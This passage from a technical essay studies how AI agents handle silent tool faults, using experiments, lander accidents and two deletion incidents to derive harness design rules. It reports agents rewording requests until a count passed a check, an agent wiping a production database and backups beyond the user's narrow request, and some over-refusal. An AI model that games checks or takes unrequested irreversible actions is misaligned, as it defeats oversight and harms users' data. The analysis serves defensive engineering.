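Permission to decline reduced wrong answers only when the agent also had evidence about whether the count was right. With only a general instruction that tools can return wrong data and that it may decline to answer, the agent gave wrong answers 73.3% of the time. Another experiment tested evidence and enforcement separately by having a second model judge each count. When the judge saw only the count and the request, 71.7% of answers were wrong if its verdict was advice, and 70.8% if the harness blocked the counts it rejected. When the judge also saw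 the results of the extra requests, 71.2% were wrong with advice and 6.1% with blocking.

A reviewing model can do better without extra requests if the response contains a clue. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM component that reviews responses marked as successful whose text reveals a failure, such as "Service under maintenance". Adding this component nearly doubled one measure of success on database questions. A response whose only fault is a count that is too high contains no such clue.

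The harness also had to hide any count that failed the check. In a version that accepted only verified counts but left failed ones visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept changing their request until another count passed, then reported that one.

Dip and colleagues also tested three stronger models, all versions of GPT-5.6, and found the same problem. The table shows the models' wrong answers under silent faults.

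| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

On average, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning helped Sol avoid most wrong answers but did not help Luna. Instructing the models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but they then answered only 20.4% of the tasks without a fault correctly, apparently because they refused to answer.

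The results for these three models call for some caution. They come from one company, and the tests ran on an internal platform at Genentech, the biotechnology firm that all three authors list as an affiliation. Genentech's policy prevents releasing the logs, which could help explain why average accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 71.8% with the warning system on, although the check should have raised no alarm there.

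### Silent faults in public services

The faults used in these experiments matter more because real services do not always reject a bad request. Dip and colleagues tested this by sending deliberately incorrect requests to 15 public services for research data. Eleven gave at least one response that was marked as successful but did not answer the request.

| Mistake in the request | Services tested | Services that gave no error and a misleading result |
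|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a filter | 15 | 10 |
| Mistyped value for a valid filter | 14 | 3 |
| More records per page than allowed | 14 | 6 |

The first mistake produced the largest errors. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, 691 times the correct number. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The iNaturalist error is more worrying in one respect, because a user would have little reason to doubt it.

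Shortened pages cause the opposite error. If an agent asks for 1,000 records and the service allows 100 per page, it may receive 100 with no message that more exist. An agent that counts what it received will report too few. Six services shortened pages this way, including GitHub's search and ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies.

The survey shows that such faults exist in real services, but it did not measure how often agents make the mistakes that trigger them. The chosen names were plausible mistakes, such as an organism filter written in the wrong form, and the services were a small selection from one field. Dip and colleagues found real examples of only these three kinds of fault. The others in their benchmark imitate known types of programming error.

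They also tested agents on nine of the services, with documentation that gave the wrong name for one filter. Without a guard, the seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

Most of the improvement came from a simpler check. Each service publishes a list of valid parameters, and the harness can reject any request that uses a name not on the list. With this check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong, as good a result as the full system's. On many services the rejection message also listed the valid names, which helped agents correct their requests.

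Checking names against a list does not catch wrong values. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave dates in the wrong format, the service ignored the date, and with the list check alone, every answer was wrong. The harness could detect this by changing the date and finding that the count stayed the same. With that check added, 20.0% of answers were wrong, but only 2.9% were correct, because most agents could not work out the right format.

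### The cost of withholding an answer

In the catalogue test, SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. It also rejected some correct counts. One of the six faults makes the service ignore the word "not". The agent's original count is still correct, but the harness's extra request returns a wrong result, so the check fails.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. The guard gives a better score when:

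λ > correct answers lost / wrong answers avoided

The next table shows this for three sets of faulty runs. Dip and colleagues wrote the new faults after finishing the method.

| Test | Wrong, without and with guard | Correct, without and with guard | Guard is better if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, original faults | 74.0%, 1.7% | 16.4%, 2.4% | 0.2 |
| Counts, new faults | 61.1%, 24.5% | 38.9%, 19.0% | 0.5 |
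| Lists of records, new faults | 37.8%, 11.5% | 56.7%, 7.1% | 1.9 |

The guard is better for counts even if a wrong answer does only moderate harm. For lists, it is better only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a correct one does good, because the guard also removed most of the correct lists.

The second row did not involve a language model. It shows what the harness would release by itself in 216 tasks, not how agents would respond to the new faults. All 53 remaining wrong counts came from faults that left the identity intact.

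The trade-off looks better when most tool calls work. If a quarter of the calls have the original faults, open-weight models without SilentGuard answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. With SilentGuard, they answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Per 100 tasks, SilentGuard therefore results in about three fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones.

Repairing the count would be better still if the repair were reliable. In another version, the harness recalculated a failed count in a different way. On the original faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. But on the new faults, it released 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of them as verified.

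Repeating a request can also fix a wrong result, but only if the fault goes away. Sending every request twice and using the second response left 74.4% of answers wrong in the catalogue test, where the faults were permanent. This method worked much better on ToolMaze, a separate benchmark, when the fault affected only the first call. Agents using it completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. The repeated calls also duplicated some bookings, payments and messages, which could do real damage outside a test.

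This method suits counts unusually well because they have an exact invariant. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations offered by 13 public services and judged that 61 allow some exact check. All the search operations do, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single item by its identifier do. For example, checking a sum would not reveal that one article's category had changed from finance to pets.

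ToolMaze has no exact checks either, so the harness learned typical patterns from correct responses and only warned the agent when a result broke one. With SilentGuard, the agent completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of earlier methods. On tasks without faults, it completed 52.5%, compared with 57.1% for one of those earlier methods alone, because the learned checks raised false alarms.

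Even an exact check relies on answers from the service it tests. Dip and colleagues built a version of the catalogue that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other answers to match the inflated counts. The full set of checks caught at most 2.8% of these errors because all the evidence came from the same faulty source.

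## What the lander failures imply for agent design

The accidents suggest six rules for engineers who build agents. The table lists each rule with the accident step that led to it and any evidence from agents. "Inference" marks a rule based on the accidents alone.

| Rule | Step in an accident | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Check the value that the decision will use, and its age | Mars Polar Lander tested the leg sensor at 40 metres but acted on a flag from 63 seconds earlier | Experiments support it |
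| Keep the mark "limit reached" with a capped value | Schiaparelli's software added up the gyroscope's limit as if it were a measurement | Inference |
| Do not assume in advance which source is wrong | Schiaparelli's engineers expected only radar faults, and Hakuto-R's filter blamed the rangefinder | Inference |
| Make a failed check change the action | Schiaparelli's software went on with the same attitude after five seconds of disagreement | Experiments support it strongly |
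| Get fresh, independent evidence before an irreversible step | Mars Polar Lander stopped its engines on an old flag, and Schiaparelli dropped its parachute on a false altitude | Mostly inference |
| Test with brief and partial faults too | Mars Polar Lander's engineers tried a sensor stuck on, but not one that switched on briefly | Experiments support it |

### A copy that looks complete

Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database and is allowed to delete the source once the copy holds the same number of records. The source has 48,200 records, but copying stopped early, after 12,500. The agent's counting tool never returns more than 10,000, so it returns 10,000 for both databases. Because the counts match, the agent deletes the source, including 35,700 records that exist nowhere else.

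The tool is saturated, as Schiaparelli's gyroscope was. A sanity check would not catch this, because 10,000 is an ordinary count, and neither would comparing the two databases, because both counts go through the same tool. Schiaparelli's two altitudes also shared a source of error, the attitude estimate, but they differed. Here the shared error makes the counts match, so the agent has no reason to check them again.

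Counting by parts exposes the limit. The harness requests a separate count for each year and adds up the results.

| Year of the records | Source, true | Source, from the tool | Copy, true | Copy, from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 2022 | 7,400 | 7,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 2023 | 9,300 | 9,300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11,900 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 13,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
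| Sum of the years | 48,200 | 42,800 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| All years in one count | 48,200 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The yearly counts should add up to the single count, but they don't for either database. They also show that the copying stopped partway through 2022, so the agent knows where to resume. The source's sum of 42,800 is still too low because two of the years reached the limit of 10,000. The harness has to keep splitting any part that returns exactly 10,000, for instance into half-years, until every part is below the limit, which brings the sum to 48,200.

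This works for almost any split. If the tool's limit is *K*, it returns min(*N*, *K*) for *N* records. For two parts with *a* and *b* records, the check is:

min(*a*, *K*) + min(*b*, *K*) = min(*a* + *b*, *K*)

If the total is within the limit, both sides equal *a* + *b* and there is no false alarm. If the total exceeds the limit, the right side is *K* and the left side is larger as long as each part contains at least one record, so even a very uneven split reveals the limit.

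One of the original faults Dip and colleagues tested was a capped total, modelled on services that report the page size as the total. Their faulty service never returned a count above 5, although the catalogue held 400 records. The seven open-weight models still gave wrong answers in 92.9% of those runs, the highest rate for any of the six faults. When the harness checked the count by counting the parts separately and withheld it, the rate was 2.0%.

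Counting records by year misses those without a date, so the harness needs a separate count for them. Equal counts also don't prove that the contents match, because the copying program could have cut every record short. Before a deletion, it would be safer to compare checksums too (short codes calculated from the records' contents).

### The mark "limit reached"

The counting tool could have prevented the problem by returning "at least 10,000". Two lower bounds can't show that two numbers are equal, so the comparison would have returned "unknown" and the agent would have had no permission to delete.

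Schiaparelli's IMU flagged its capped readings, but the software did not carry the flag into the attitude estimate. To be useful, the flag has to stay with every value that software calculates from a capped reading. For example, the difference between two capped counts is unknown, not zero.

An engineer can't expect the surrounding software to add the mark. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) includes an October 2026 survey of programs that run language models or pass messages to them, which found none that annotates failed tool results. Some agent frameworks add guidance or retry after a failed call, but a capped count is returned as a success, so a failure handler would not run.

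Showing the mark to the model is not enough either. In Dip and colleagues' test of capped totals, 83.9% of answers were wrong even with a warning that the count had failed a check. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 23.6%. A "limit reached" mark is similar to their warning but might work better because it explains the fault. Even so, the program that authorises the deletion should also read the mark.

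### A message that used to be true

Now suppose the counting tool has no limit. At 9:00 the copying program finishes with 48,200 records in both databases and returns "copy complete". Customers keep adding records to the source, and by 11:00 it has 48,950. The agent then finds the message in its earlier results and deletes the source, losing 750 records.

The message was correct when the agent received it. The copying program would pass a test at 11:00, just as Mars Polar Lander's sensor passed its health test. The harness should instead store the time with the message and discard the message when either database changes. Alternatively, it could count the records again just before the deletion. It would have to block new records before counting, or a customer could add one between the count and the deletion.

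*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates the same fault in a coding agent. The agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent did not see the change. When asked about an order of 60, it answered that the order did not qualify. *STT-Arena* (2026) lists acting on an outdated state as one of the main failures of the models it tested, which often repeated similar calls without checking what had changed.

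Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, compared ways to prevent this. In a simulated booking system, the agent read the location of a clinic session, and the session moved while the agent was making the booking. The original page then showed the new location, so the agent only had to reread that page to find the change. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Information at the confirmation step | Correct bookings |
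|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the source, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The current location | 15 of 16 |

In a second task, an insurer's reimbursement limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 looked up the new limit unprompted and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right on its own and 9 of 10 when it was shown the current policy again, although that improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The same model can therefore recheck reliably in one task and almost never in another, so an engineer can't count on a model to recheck.

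Limits on how many actions agents can use for checking may be part of the reason. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a test in which agents inherited a memory with an outdated rule. They rarely looked at the source record when they could use two of their six actions for checking, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could use four. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents seldom used helpful information they came across during a task. Their success rate rose from about 56% to 76% when the same information was in the task prompt.

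For the database, these results favour a harness that does the new count itself and shows it to the agent at the moment of deletion. A line in the prompt asking the agent to recheck would probably help much less.

### When a check fails

Suppose the count by parts gives 12,500 records for the copy, while the copying program's log lists 48,200 records written. Always trusting the log would repeat the mistake of Schiaparelli's engineers, and always trusting the count could repeat the mistake of Hakuto-R's engineers. The harness can instead request a few records from 2024 directly from the copy. The log is wrong if those records are missing, and the count is wrong if they are there.

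Before the agent starts work, an engineer has to choose a test for deciding between conflicting sources. An agent left to resolve the conflict itself may explain it away, as GLM-5.2 did with the false pet category in the *RITE* experiments. That single case doesn't establish how often agents side with the wrong source.

There is much better evidence for making a failed check change what the agent does, since withholding a doubtful count worked far better than a warning. The harness also has to control which counts the agent requests. When Dip and colleagues left failed counts visible, 130 of the 266 wrong answers came from agents that had changed their request until another count passed. An agent allowed to delete the source database "once the counts agree" could likewise count only the records from 2021, where both databases have 6,100. The harness should therefore accept only a comparison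 that covers every record.

How firmly it should act depends on how often the check itself is wrong. SilentGuard estimates this from the number of correct results, *n*, on which a check has held without exception:

estimated false-alarm rate = 1 / (*n* + 2)

The harness withholds a value only if this false-alarm rate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 correct results. Otherwise, it only warns. Exact rules, such as parts adding up to a total, count as having no false alarms. Hakuto-R's filter could be wrong, but it was treated like an exact rule, because a single large disagreement was enough to exclude the rangefinder permanently.

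There is little evidence for this threshold. None of the learned checks in the ToolMaze tests reached it, and withholding on those checks gave a success rate of 32.1%, close to the 33.5% for warning.

A second language model is a particularly fallible check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes an early monitor that asked a model whether an answer was made up. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. In the final version, a rejection prompts the agent to revise its answer and resubmit it once, so a false rejection adds one more attempt.

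### Before a step that nobody can undo

Neither lander could restart its descent after the wrong command. Deletion is the equivalent step in the database task, so the harness should collect its strongest evidence before a deletion, even if it lets the agent work with doubtful values earlier. That evidence should be new and should not come through the tool whose result it is meant to confirm.

SPARC, a component of the toolkit that Wright and colleagues describe, already checks tool calls before they run. It uses fixed rules to catch missing or malformed parameters and a language model to judge whether the call makes sense. In tests on airline tasks, the share that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30% with SPARC. But SPARC works from the conversation, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. In the database example, these would contain two counts of 10,000, and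 SPARC could reasonably conclude that the condition for deletion had been met.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) comes closer to the rule. It deals with actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error or a time-out. Before the agent repeats such an action, a small program checks whether the intended result already exists. This improved reliability, but it protects against doing something twice, which is a different danger from deleting something based on false information.

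Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the danger either. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmarks it discusses count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later proves out of date.

### A production database deleted in February 2026

An accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resembles the database example. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes the accident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog alexeyondata, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

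Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a *state file*. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build new ones. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Grigorev copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live platform for his courses. It then said it would remove the duplicates through Terraform because this was "cleaner and simpler". The command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of coursework and the database's automatic backups. Amazon found a surviving backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the data after 24 hours.

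The agent mistook a record of one set of resources for a record of another. It would probably have stopped if it had compared the resources Terraform was about to delete with the duplicates it had just identified. But the case doesn't fully match the example, because no tool returned a false value at the decisive step. The older file described the live platform correctly, and Terraform carried out the command as given. Grigorev blames himself for leaving such commands to the agent, which had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate.

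His remedies resemble several of the rules. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. Terraform and Amazon both block deletion until someone removes the protection, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores a backup and runs a query on it, which is better evidence that the backup works than a success message.

A second incident fits the pattern better but is less well documented. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records a product manager's report that Google's coding agent misread a failed command to create a folder, carried on and destroyed his files. So neither incident is a well-documented case of a deployed agent doing damage because a tool gave it a false or outdated value.

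### Faults to include in tests

A test in which the database is unreachable would reveal little about the dangers in this example. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents admitted having no result in 78.1% of runs when the operating system refused access, but in only 22.2% when they received shortened data. An engineer should therefore also test with a copy that is 90% complete, a count that stops at a limit and a message that went out of date a minute ago.

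How long a fault lasts also matters. Dip and colleagues varied fault duration on ToolMaze and compared agents that sent each call once with agents that sent it twice and used the second result.

| Calls affected by the fault | Success with one call | Success with two calls |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 39.9% | 60.4% |
| The first two | 32.5% | 56.0% |
| All | 25.6% | 27.0% |

Sending every call twice would seem an excellent remedy if engineers tested it only against brief faults, and almost useless if they tested it only against permanent ones. Mars Polar Lander's engineers had tested only with lasting signals.

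A test is also worthless if the fault never reaches the software, as happened when technicians wired the lander's leg sensors wrongly. Kadu and colleagues guard against this by checking, before an agent takes each test, that the change occurs at the right moment, that the task still has a solution and that the grading program can distinguish good behaviour from bad. They also altered finished test records to see whether their system would detect the changes. It rejected all 26 corrupted records in one set but missed 14 of 39 in another.

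### Where the comparison breaks down

Most agents have more time than a lander. An agent that can't confirm a count can leave the source database alone, and the company pays for some extra storage. It can also move the source to an archive for a month instead of deleting it, so the step can be reversed. The landers couldn't safely do nothing, although Schiaparelli could have waited longer on its parachute. False rejections therefore do less harm with most agents, so their checks can be stricter. This advantage shrinks if the agent has a deadline, for example when it trades shares or responds to a network attack.

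An agent can also ask a person, but that person needs the right information. Grigorev read the agent's announcement before the deletion and let the agent continue because the announcement seemed logical. A list of the resources it was about to delete would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake.

Repeating a tool call is of limited use against false results. The lander's leg sensors gave correct readings within milliseconds of the false ones, but a counting tool capped at 10,000 returns the same wrong total when asked again. In tests on real public services whose documentation misnamed a filter, Dip and colleagues found that sending each request twice left 89.5% of answers wrong. On ToolMaze, the same method repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness can safely repeat a request that only reads data, but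 it should not automatically repeat one that changes something.

Many tool results also have no physical bounds. An altitude below ground is impossible, but a database could plausibly hold either 10,000 or 48,200 records. Engineers have to check logical relationships instead, such as whether parts add up to a total, but a name, a category or a summary may have no such relationship to check.

A radar always measures the same quantity, but an agent writes each request anew and may request the wrong data. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from the real services to test their count check, which would have caught only 8. In 38 cases the check passed because the agent had written a different query from the one the task required, and the service had answered that query consistently. To catch such an error, the harness would have to compare the request with the task.

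Agents are also less repeatable than landing software, which responds the same way to the same inputs. In Kraishan's experiments, two fault-free runs of the same task often ended differently. One accidental button press was enough to expose Mars Polar Lander's fault, but a single successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent mishandles a certain fault 5% of the time, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing 20 independent tests. Even 60 tests would miss the problem about 5% of the time. A fixed rule in the harness, such as blocking deletions while any count is at its limit, needs far fewer tests because it doesn't depend on the model's output.
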